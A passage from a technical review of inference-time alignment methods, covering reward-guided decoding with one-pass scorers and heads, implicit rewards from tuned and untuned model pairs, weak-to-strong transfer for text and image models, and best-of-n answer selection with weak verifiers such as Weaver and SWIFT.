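If the second loss reaches zero everywhere, each prefix has the same score as its best one-token extension. This holds at every step to the end of the text, so a prefix's score equals the reward of its best possible completion. To find the highest score among the possible next tokens, an ordinary scorer would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, while FaRMA runs only once.

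The argument for this target is that earlier scorers can give a higher score to a prefix that leads to a worse response. Suppose a risky opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6, with equal probability under the base model, while a safe opening always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding learns the averages, 0 and 4, so it scores the safe opening higher even though the best response begins with the risky one. The researchers' own 2024 method, which trains on preference pairs cut to the same length, has a related fault. Suppose the best response and two poor ones share an opening, and each is compared once with a response that has a rival opening. If the best response wins and the poor ones lose, the shared opening wins only one comparison in three, and the scorer learns to score it lower.

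FaRMA would score the risky opening 6 and rank it first. The soft value also ranks it first unless β exceeds about 3. With β = 1, the soft value is 5.3 for the risky opening and 4 for the other. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value should not depend on the base model, since the base model is what guidance is meant to improve. That holds if the aim is to find the highest-reward response, however unlikely it is. With a KL penalty, however, the probability of reaching that response matters.

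Guidance can be harmful if it ignores how likely the base model is to complete an opening well. Suppose the base model completes the risky opening well only one time in a million, and a single token decides the outcome. The opening's best-case score is still 6, but its soft value with β = 1 is −5.8. If the base model is equally likely to write either opening, a decoder guided by best-case scores picks the risky one 88% of the time. Guidance at the next token then raises the chance of the good ending from one in a million to only 14%. The average reward is −3.3, worse than the −1 that the unguided model would get. If the decoder considers only the ten most likely tokens, it would probably never reach the good ending.

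Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. Among 100,000 tokens with independent, normally distributed scoring errors, the largest error averages more than four standard deviations above zero. Training then copies part of that error into the score of the prefix. The experiments do not measure how serious this is.

Their results are still good. The base models were a 1-billion-parameter Llama for summarizing Reddit posts and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia for dialogue. A separate full-text reward model scored the responses.

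| Method | Summaries: average reward | Summaries: minutes for 100 | Dialogue: average reward | Dialogue: minutes for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| Scorer trained on cut-off pairs | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | not tested | not tested | 1.41 | 3 |

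FaRMA took 2.99 seconds per summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for conventional token-by-token guidance. It still took more than twice as long as unguided decoding because the scorer was as large as the base model. The half-size scorer was faster but lost almost two thirds of the gain in dialogue.

FaRMA's speed advantage is well established, but its quality advantage is less certain. In dialogue, it leads the scorer trained on cut-off pairs by 0.17, which could be chance because the standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19. Its dialogue responses also averaged 90 tokens, compared with 63 to 77 for the other token-by-token methods, and length alone can raise a reward model's score. CARDS, which accepts or rejects whole segments, reached 2.60 on summaries with a stricter threshold, but took 78 minutes. Rashid and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge and describe FaRMA's win rate as competitive.

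It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the best-case target. No experiment trains the same one-pass model on average rewards, or on the first loss alone. Since RAD-Q works well with ordinary labels, the speed could come from the architecture, and the improvement in rewards from some part of the training other than the best-case target.

### Heads on a frozen generator

The base model computes a hidden state for each prefix, so a small head that reads this state can replace a separate scorer. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) trains such a head to make a model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions from a developer. The head compares the current hidden state with the hidden states of the system prompt, computes a new state, and takes the dot product of that new state with each token's embedding to score the token. It is trained on about 65,000 pairs of responses,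 where one response in each pair follows the system prompt better than the other.

The complete method adds another signal, called contrastive, which is the difference between the base model's token scores with the real system prompt and its scores with a neutral placeholder. This signal needs no training but requires running the base model a second time for every token. Results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o mini grading responses from 1 to 5, show what each part contributes.

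| Method | Average grade | Time per token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 3.25 | 1.00× | 2.9 GB |
| Head alone | 3.43 | 1.04× | 3.1 GB |
| Full-text reward model on each candidate (ARGS) | 3.19 | 5.13× | 10.2 GB |
| Separate fine-tuned one-pass scorer (GenARM) | 3.74 | 2.80× | 6.4 GB |
| Contrastive signal alone | 3.68 | 2.02× | 3.0 GB |
| Head and contrastive signal (SyRuP) | 3.95 | 2.18× | 3.1 GB |

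The head alone did better than the full-text reward model and took about a fifth of the time per token, but it achieved only 37% of GenARM's gain. The rank limit is unlikely to explain the gap, because GenARM also computes its token scores from products of hidden states and embeddings. GenARM can adapt its hidden states to the task, whereas the head must use those the base model computed for predicting text. This may be the main reason for the gap, although the two methods also differ in their training losses. When Kim and colleagues added the head to the contrastive signal, the grade rose by 0.27 and the time per token by about 8%, so even a weak head can be worth adding.

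A head with nonlinear layers can avoid the rank limit with moderate computation. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the video platform Kuaishou, where a model recommends an item by writing its identifier one code at a time. The head joins two of the generator's hidden states to an embedding of the candidate code and passes them through several small nonlinear layers, together with results stored for earlier codes. It has to run separately for each candidate, but each run is short. Because the nonlinear layers combine the hidden states with the candidate, the rank of the resulting score table can exceed the width of the hidden state.

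Yang and colleagues compared this head with a scorer built from a full decoder block of the same kind as the generator's. With the head, the predicted click reward was 0.27% lower, but the system served 1.28 times as many requests per second. Guidance for clicks with the head raised that reward by 3.23% over the unguided system, which is roughly 92% of the full block's gain. In a two-week test with real users, guidance with the head raised the click rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. That test did not include the full block, so the 92% is based only on predicted rewards. A recommendation is also only a few codes long, so errors have less room to build up than in a long text.

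### Which rewards a cheap head can handle

A one-pass head should be enough when a token's effect on the reward depends on a modest number of context features, as it does for toxicity and sentiment. Insults are undesirable after most prefixes, and a few features, such as negation or quotation, explain many of the exceptions. The same should hold for style and general tone.

It should fail when the reward depends on exact pairings between many contexts and many tokens, as with the list of permitted names. Checking that a citation belongs to the right case, or that a product code matches its description, also depends on such pairings. The number of tokens matters as well as the number of contexts. If only the choice of the next digit matters, the relevant part of the table has ten columns, so its rank is at most ten, however many sums it covers.

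A one-pass head can also fail on arithmetic because h(x) must already contain the answer before the scorer has seen any candidate. A full scorer can take the candidate "7" as input and use all its layers to check whether it fits, while a one-pass scorer must compute in advance how good each digit would be. A head on a frozen generator is more limited still because it can use only what the generator has already computed, and a generator that cannot solve the problem may not have computed the answer. None of these experiments tests a one-pass head on mathematical reasoning.

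A developer who still has the full scorer can check the one-pass head against it before relying on the head. Both models score the same candidate tokens for a sample of prefixes produced by guided decoding. The developer then subtracts each model's average score for each prefix, because adding the same constant to every candidate's score has no effect on decoding. The remaining differences between the two models' scores should be small compared with the β used in decoding.

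## Recovering a reward from two language models

A language model tuned on a reward can replace the reward model if the untuned version is also available. If tuning made a response more likely, it probably received a high reward, and the size of the increase indicates how high. Researchers call the resulting score an implicit reward. It can also come from a model tuned with DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model.

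### The identity

The formula for the target distribution already contains the reward. Let p be the untuned model and q the tuned one, and suppose that tuning reached the target exactly, so that q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing by p(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(y) = β × log(q(y)/p(y)) + β × log Z.

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a decoder compares responses to the same prompt.

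In the political example from Wang and colleagues, the two responses have rewards of 1 and 2. Tuning with β = 1 moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.768 and 0.232. The log ratios of the new to the old probabilities are −0.16 and 0.84, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. A user who no longer knows β can still rank the responses, because β only changes the scale.

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum with one term per token. Here is a three-token response with β = 0.5:

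| Token | Untuned probability | Tuned probability | β × log ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| help | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The whole response has a probability of 0.04 before tuning and 0.16 after it, and 0.5 × log 4 is also 0.69.

The exact decoding rule implies that each token's term is the change in soft value that the token causes, so the running total is the soft value of the prefix minus that of the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to judge unfinished text. The two language models provide a value for every prefix without rollouts or a separate value model, even if the original reward model could score only finished text.

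Multiplying the untuned model's probabilities by these ratios gives the tuned model's probabilities. The ratios become useful when the decoder applies them to a different base model or at a different strength.

### Steering a larger model with a small pair

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use a small pair to approximate the result of tuning a large model. For each candidate token, their method, emulated fine-tuning, computes

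large base probability × (small tuned probability / small untuned probability)

and rescales the results to sum to 1. One of their examples asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The untuned models tend to give the year instead. The small tuned model answers with a place but does not know which one, while the large model knows the city. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Next word | Large base | Small untuned | Small tuned | Ratio | Guided |
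|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| The right city | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.675 |
| A wrong city | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.225 |

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families on two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model 1, the combination averaged nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the models that supplied the tuning.

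*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. It reports that guiding Llama-2-70B with a 7-billion-parameter pair closes 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version, on average over five measures. The first four rows below come from that experiment, and the others use pairs tuned for mathematics or code. All figures are percentages.

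| Task | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Guided 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| GSM8K, chat pair | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| GSM8K, mathematics pair | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |
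| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Stack Overflow Python problems | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

The percentage of the gap closed overstates the method's benefit when the untuned model can barely follow instructions. On open-ended instructions, the tuned 7B model alone closes 91% of the gap, and combining it with the 70B model adds only 5.5 points. On the Stack Overflow problems, the combination does worse than the tuned 7B model alone. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that a larger general-purpose model adds little once a small one has specialised in code.

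### What the pair requires

Token-by-token guidance requires the base model's token probabilities and a vocabulary that all three models share. Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with only the five highest log probabilities at each step, but some services return only text.

The decoder also has to run both small models at every token. With a 7B pair and a 70B base model, this adds roughly 20% to the computation, while a pair as large as the base model would triple it. The measured slowdown was greater. On one set of questions, Mitchell and colleagues generated 6.1 tokens per second with guidance and 9.3 with the 70B model alone. They raised the guided speed to 15.1, without changing the output, by using the small tuned model to draft eight tokens at a time, which the other two models then checked in one pass.

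Weak-to-strong search doesn't need a shared vocabulary or access to the large model's probabilities. It is a block-wise beam search in which the large model drafts continuations and the small pair's running totals determine which partial responses to keep. If the vocabularies differ, the software converts the continuations to plain text and splits them into the small models' tokens before scoring. Because the large model writes all the text, the output stays reasonably close to what it would write unguided.

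Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4-turbo. The search raised the length-corrected win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The small models used for guidance had win rates of only about 10% on their own.

Another solution to mismatched vocabularies is to combine the models' predictions for the next byte of text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to guide Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different vocabulary. The guided model consistently outperformed both the unguided Llama and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

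### Training a reward model in this form

A developer who still has the preference data can train a single reward model instead of keeping two language models. GenARM, from Xu and colleagues, defines the reward of a response as the sum of the log probabilities that a language model assigns to its tokens. Training uses the standard reward-model loss, with these sums as the scores. Decoding multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. One pass of the reward model scores the whole vocabulary.

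GenARM's rewards are log probabilities, so they cannot be positive, and the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. These constraints do not limit the preferences or targets that GenARM can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that adding some constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt turns any reward into a log probability, and adding a constant changes neither the preferences nor the target.

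This proof concerns whole responses and does not make the token-by-token rule exact. Suppose there are three possible responses with equal rewards, one beginning with A and two with B, and the base model chooses A half the time. Guidance should change nothing. But the only way to write this reward as a log-probability gives each response a probability of 1/3, so A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. With β = 1, multiplying by these probabilities and renormalizing lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.33. A tuned and untuned pair would avoid this error, because equal rewards would leave the tuned model unchanged and every ratio at 1. A trained GenARM model need not show the bias this strongly, since preference pairs do not fully determine its token probabilities.

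Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with other methods on 300 dialogue prompts, using a 7B base model, a 7B reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. The scores below are against the same base model tuned directly with DPO, and count a tie as half a win.

| Method | Score against DPO | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q⋆ | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |

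GenARM also scored 69% in direct comparisons with both ARGS, which applies a full-text reward model to prefixes, and Transfer Q⋆, which scores completions. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is about three points, so GenARM and DPO are effectively tied. The test put Transfer Q⋆ at a disadvantage because its completions were only 20 tokens long, so the reward model often still had to score unfinished text.

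A 7B GenARM model can also guide a larger base model. With Tulu2-70B as the base, it closed more than 70% of the gap to the DPO-tuned 70B model when responses were compared with Tulu2-7B's. When they were compared with GPT-4's, it closed over 60% of the gap after correcting for length and 50% without the correction. Best-of-16 with a conventional reward model beat GenARM on the length-corrected comparison with GPT-4 but lost to it head-to-head. Xu and colleagues attribute best-of-16's length-corrected win to its shorter responses. GenARM also beat the unguided model in a test by another group, Kim and colleagues.

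### Implicit and explicit values

If a developer has enough data to train either a tuned pair or a conventional prefix scorer, the choice depends on how the decoder uses the scores. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two, calling the pair's log ratio an implicit value and the prefix scorer's output an explicit value. In the fairest comparison, both are derived from Llama-2-7B and the same preference data.

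The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. After every 30-token chunk, the search keeps the best two of four candidates.

| Base model | Unguided | Implicit, each token | Implicit, chunks | Explicit, chunks | Implicit for tokens, explicit for chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
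| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

For choosing among chunks, the implicit value gave on average about half the gain of the explicit value. The implicit value did better for choosing single tokens. It slightly raised the scores that a separate reward model gave to all four models' responses, whereas the explicit value lowered three of the four, including Mistral's, which fell from 2.05 to −0.85.

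A plausible reason is that tuning directly trains a language model to change each token's probability, while a prefix scorer has to detect one token's small effect on a forecast for the whole response. Choosing a single token also involves the error in only that token's term, whereas comparing chunks adds up the errors of many terms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the difference.

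The combined method, Integrated Value Guidance, uses the implicit value to adjust tokens and the explicit value to choose chunks. It did best with the two Llama models, but explicit chunk search alone did better with Mistral and Mixtral. Chunk search alone also takes less time, because it doesn't run the small pair at every token, and the researchers suggest it may be the more practical choice.

### Transfer between image and video models

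Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply the same idea to flow models. These generators turn random noise into an image or video by following a learned velocity, which specifies how each step should change the current state. Their method, AlignGraft, runs a large untuned model and a small tuned and untuned pair on the same noisy state, then follows

large model's velocity + w × (small tuned velocity − small untuned velocity),

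where w sets the strength of the guidance.

The velocity difference serves the same purpose as a token's probability ratio. If the small model's tuning reached its target, the ratio of the tuned model's probability density to the untuned model's at a noisy state equals the average of exp(r/β) over the images the untuned model could still produce from that state, divided by Z. This is the exponentiated soft value, and it is available at every noise level. The velocity difference gives the direction that increases this value, in the units the large model's sampler already uses.

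The first row below uses a reward for correct composition, such as the number and position of objects. The other rows use learned measures of human preference.

| Small pair and large model | Training reward | Measure | Large model, unguided | Small tuned model | Large model, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2.5B to 8B | GenEval | GenEval | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2.5B to 8B | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | 0.307 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
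| FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-Krea, equal size | HPS v2.1 | HPS v2.1 | 0.305 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| Wan video models, 1.3B to 14B | HPS v2.1 | HPS v2.1 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.284 |

The PickScore row is the most convincing because its results are scored with a different measure from the one used as the training reward. The other rows use the same measure for both. In the video test, other preference measures also improved, and motion quality did not fall. None of the experiments includes a directly tuned large model, so it is unknown how much of the possible gain the transfer recovers.

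The three networks must share a compressed image representation and noise process, much as language models must share a vocabulary for token-by-token guidance. Xie and colleagues prove that the velocity adjustment is exact at each noise level and in each random sampling step. The adjustment is still approximate over a whole run because the small model's predictions replace the large model's.

### Where the recovered reward goes wrong

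The identity recovers the intended reward only if tuning reached the target. Any tuned model is optimal for some reward, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, but that reward describes what tuning changed. If tuning in the political example stopped early and raised the neutral response's probability only to 0.16, the recovered difference between the rewards would be 0.54 instead of 1. Stronger guidance can compensate for a uniform shortfall like this, but it also amplifies side effects of tuning, such as longer answers.

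Isolating the reward also requires dividing by the probabilities of the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. Llama-2-chat was first trained on example responses, so dividing its probabilities by those of the original Llama-2 mixes the effects of this supervised training with those of reinforcement learning. That ratio is still fine for imitating a chat model.

A small pair can steer the large model toward a worse choice because the pair's values depend on how the small model would finish the text. Suppose a mathematics problem has a hard and an easy method, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The small untuned model succeeds 10% of the time with the hard method and 60% with the easy one, while the large model succeeds 90% of the time with the hard method and 80% with the easy one. With β = 0.25, the pair multiplies the odds of the easy method by 5.2, whereas the large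 model's own soft values would multiply them by 0.89. The error disappears if both models complete the text equally well, which may be why the pair closed much more of the gap on open-ended instructions than on GSM8K or code.

Rare tokens cause another problem. Emulated fine-tuning is equivalent to multiplying the small tuned model's probability for each token by the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's. If the small untuned model gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the large one gives it 0.001, the token's weight rises a hundredfold, though both probabilities may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this ratio for tokens with a low probability under the small tuned model. The best filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter filters increased them.

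Setting the guidance too strong magnifies all of these errors. If a token's ratio is too high by a factor of 1.5, cubing it makes it too high by a factor of 3.4. In the Stable Diffusion tests by Xie and colleagues, five of six measures rose and then fell as w increased, while the score for legible text levelled off. Preference and composition scores peaked at w between about 2 and 4. Beyond that, the PickScore pair produced garish colours and the composition pair replaced scenes with plain white backgrounds.

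## Choosing among finished answers without the original scorer

A user who cannot steer individual tokens can still use best-of-n sampling, but often lacks the check needed to select an answer. Answer keys and human raters are seldom available, a proof checker works only on formal proofs, and a reference translation exists only for sentences that someone has already translated. A strong verifier may exist but take more computation than generating the answers. The user then needs a substitute, which can score the complete text without having to predict how an unfinished answer will end.

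The loss is easy to measure on questions with known answers. The generation-verification gap is the share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer, minus the share for which the selector picks a correct one. If the samples include a correct answer to 90 of 100 questions and the selector picks one for 70, the gap is 20 points. If a single sampled answer is correct half the time, a perfect selector would gain 40 points and this one gains 20, so its recovered gain is 20/40, or 0.5.

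Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured the gap on four sets of mathematics and exam questions. Two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 100 answers to every question. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the gap in parentheses. Weaver is the researchers' method.

| Selector | 70B generator | Recovered gain | 8B generator | Recovered gain |
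|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single answer) | 68.4 (23.5) | 0 | 47.2 (50.2) | 0 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 (19.7) | 0.16 | 57.2 (40.2) | 0.20 |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7 (19.2) | 0.18 | 55.7 (41.7) | 0.17 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1 (22.8) | 0.03 | 53.9 (43.5) | 0.13 |
| Weaver | 87.7 (4.2) | 0.82 | 70.0 (27.4) | 0.45 |
| Perfect checker | 91.9 (0) | 1 | 97.4 (0) | 1 |

The perfect checker does better with the smaller model than with the larger one. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a weaker model spreads its answers over more of the options, so 100 attempts nearly always include the right letter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the 8B model's samples included the right answer for 95.2% of the questions, compared with 81.0% for the 70B model. A checker with the answer key accepts lucky guesses, which a verifier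 that checks the reasoning may rightly reject. Part of the smaller model's gap between the perfect checker and the selector therefore comes from guesses rather than good answers the selector missed.

### Comparing the answers with each other

Majority voting needs no scorer. It picks the final answer that the most samples share, so it fails when most samples make the same mistake or when good answers seldom match word for word. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language Ranker*, found that majority voting with Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 25.1% to 44.9%. On short Python programs, accuracy stayed at the single-sample level of 41.9%.

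Machine translation is an older case of the same problem. Measures such as BLEU need a human reference, which a new sentence does not have. One remedy is a reference-free metric, also called quality estimation, which is a model trained on human ratings that takes only the source sentence and the translation as input. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the samples as references for each other. It scores each candidate y by the average of u(y, y′) over the other samples y′, where u is a reference-based metric, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting, but two good translations rarely use identical words.

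For example, suppose the source sentence says that a contract ends in May, and u is the share of words that two translations have in common:

- "The contract ends in May" shares three of its five words with the second candidate and four with the third, for an average of 0.7.
- "The agreement expires in May" shares three and two, for an average of 0.5.
- "The contract ends in March" shares four and two, for an average of 0.6.

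A vote would be a three-way tie, but the first translation, which is correct, has the highest average. The translation with the wrong month still scores above a correct paraphrase, because word overlap is a crude metric. A learned metric may avoid that error but make others. The method also needs more computation than a reference-free metric, with 4,950 pairwise comparisons for 100 samples instead of 100 evaluations.

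Like any scorer used for both selection and grading, the metric will overstate the improvement that human readers see. Suppose the metric's scores and human ratings of the candidates for a sentence are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4. Picking the best of 50 by the metric then raises the metric's score by 2.25 standard deviations on average, but the human rating by only 0.9 (0.4 × 2.25). Grading with a second automatic metric removes the bias only if the two metrics make independent errors, and metrics trained on the same ratings probably share some errors. Human raters avoid this problem, and in Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiments they noticed a loss of fluency that the automatic measure did not detect.

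### Weighting many weak verifiers

Open-source reward models, and language models prompted to act as judges, can score almost any answer, though not reliably. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected 33 of these weak verifiers, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so the poor verifiers can outweigh the good ones in a plain average.

A high public ranking does not ensure that a reward model will select good answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench reached 78.2%, compared with 78.0% for a single answer without selection and 94.4% for the best reward model in the pool. With enough labelled questions, a user could find that best model or fit a weight for each verifier. But with labels for only 1% of the questions, logistic regression, a standard way to fit such weights, reached 70.5%, which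 is worse than not selecting.

Weaver gets most of its information from unlabelled answers:

1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then turns them into votes of "correct" or "incorrect". A few labelled questions determine the threshold.
2. It drops verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote, unless nearly all the answers really are correct or incorrect.
3. It estimates how often each verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, by finding the rates that best reproduce how often each pair of verifiers votes alike. The labelled questions also supply the overall share of correct answers.
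4. It combines the votes by Bayes' rule into a probability that each answer is correct, and keeps the answer with the highest probability.

The third step works because accurate verifiers agree more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. If c is twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, their c values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their c values.

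An observer who sees only the votes finds that the first verifier agrees with the second on 74% of answers and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on 56%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of the first verifier's c, so that verifier is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Assuming that most verifiers beat chance rules out 10%.

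These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. A verifier with accuracy a multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/(1 − a) if it accepts the answer, and divides them by the same factor if it rejects it. The factors for the three verifiers are 9, 4 and 1.5. If the first accepts an answer and the other two reject it, even odds become 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1. Weaver would rate that answer as probably correct, although an unweighted majority vote would reject it.

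All of this assumes that the verifiers make errors independently. Suppose two verifiers are copies of a model that is right 60% of the time, and a third is independently right 80% of the time. The copies always agree, so the same calculation rates them as perfect and the third as 56% accurate. With 33 verifiers, one such pair would distort the estimates less, but several of the reward models in the study are fine-tuned versions of the same 8B Llama model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that their filtering step also reduced the dependence between verifiers. Filtering raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

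The number of labels needed is less clear. The paper puts the requirement at 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark. One of its ablations gives an average accuracy of 79% with a fixed threshold, about 84% with 1% of the questions labelled, and about 87% with 5%, but another reports the highest figure already at 1%. Choosing a filtering rule also takes labels, and the best rule differed between benchmarks.

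Weaver's advantage is largest on the hardest questions. On GPQA Diamond it reached 72.1%, compared with 47.4% for majority voting and 61.1% for the best single verifier, a language-model judge. On MATH500 it reached 93.4%, slightly less than the best reward model in the pool, so its benefit there was removing the need to find that model. Besides lucky guesses, possible causes of the lower recovered gain with the 8B generator include the size of the verifiers, which all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the smaller share of correct answers.

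### Distilling the verifiers into one small model

Running all 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes far more computation than generating the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore distilled Weaver into a model with about 400 million parameters. The small model takes the question and one answer as input and is trained to reproduce Weaver's probability that the answer is correct.

The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in verification compute. It also reports that the full system uses 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (here, 10^18 arithmetic operations each) and the small model 1.01, which is a reduction of only 97%. The two percentages are compatible if the 1.01 includes the compute for generating the 100 answers. The small model adds 0.57% to that compute, so verification alone falls by more than 99.9%. After distillation, nearly all the remaining compute goes into generating the answers.

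The paper is also inconsistent about how much of Weaver's quality the small model keeps. The abstract gives 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, the introduction 98.7% of its accuracy gains, and the conclusion 98.2% of its performance. Accuracy and gains are different quantities: if unguided accuracy is 60% and the full system reaches 80%, keeping 98.7% of the accuracy means reaching 78.96%, which is 94.8% of the gain.

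The results in the paper's appendix support none of the three claims. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the small model reached 86.0% accuracy and the full system 87.9%, so the small model kept 97.8% of the full system's accuracy. It kept at most 98.1% on any single benchmark. Single-answer accuracy was 68.4%, and the small model kept 90% of the full system's gain over that baseline. The appendix also shows how the result depends on the share of the data used for training.

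| Training share | Average accuracy | Accuracy kept | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% | 78% | 0% |
| 10% | 71.3% | 81% | 15% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 86% | 35% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 93% | 67% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 98% | 90% |

The share of accuracy kept can be misleading because the selector in the first row keeps 78% despite being no more accurate than a single answer.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the small model generalizable, but they trained and tested it on the same benchmarks and report no tests on other tasks. The steep rise in the table suggests that it learned a lot about these particular kinds of question. They also do not say whether the 80:20 split separated questions or only answers. If answers to the same question appeared in both parts, the small model could have learned which final answer was right, and its accuracy on new questions would be lower.

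This may not matter much to a user with a steady supply of similar questions, because the full system can label past answers without a complete answer key and the small model can check new ones. A user with a new kind of question would have to run the 33 verifiers again to produce training data.

### Scoring answers from the generator's hidden states

A small head on the generator's hidden states can also score finished answers. The heads described here learn from finished answers labelled correct or incorrect, so they need an answer key, or tests for code, during training but not afterwards. By contrast, PPO's value model has no training target for finished text, and it chose no better than chance in the sentiment task.

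Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a head called SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all the generator's layers into one long list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns the list into a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the answer is the weighted average

Σ g_t × r_t / Σ g_t,

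so the head can learn to ignore most tokens and concentrate on a few, such as those of the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the head has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models it competes with have around 7 to 13 billion. Guo and colleagues trained a separate head for each generator and benchmark, on 6,000 questions with eight answers each.

The table averages the reported accuracies over all nine combinations of three generators (3 to 8 billion parameters) and three numbers of answers to choose from (4, 16 or 64). The fine-tuned model is a 7B reward model trained further on SWIFT's data.

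| Benchmark | Single answer | Best off-the-shelf reward model | Fine-tuned reward model | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 71.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 50.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 61.5 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

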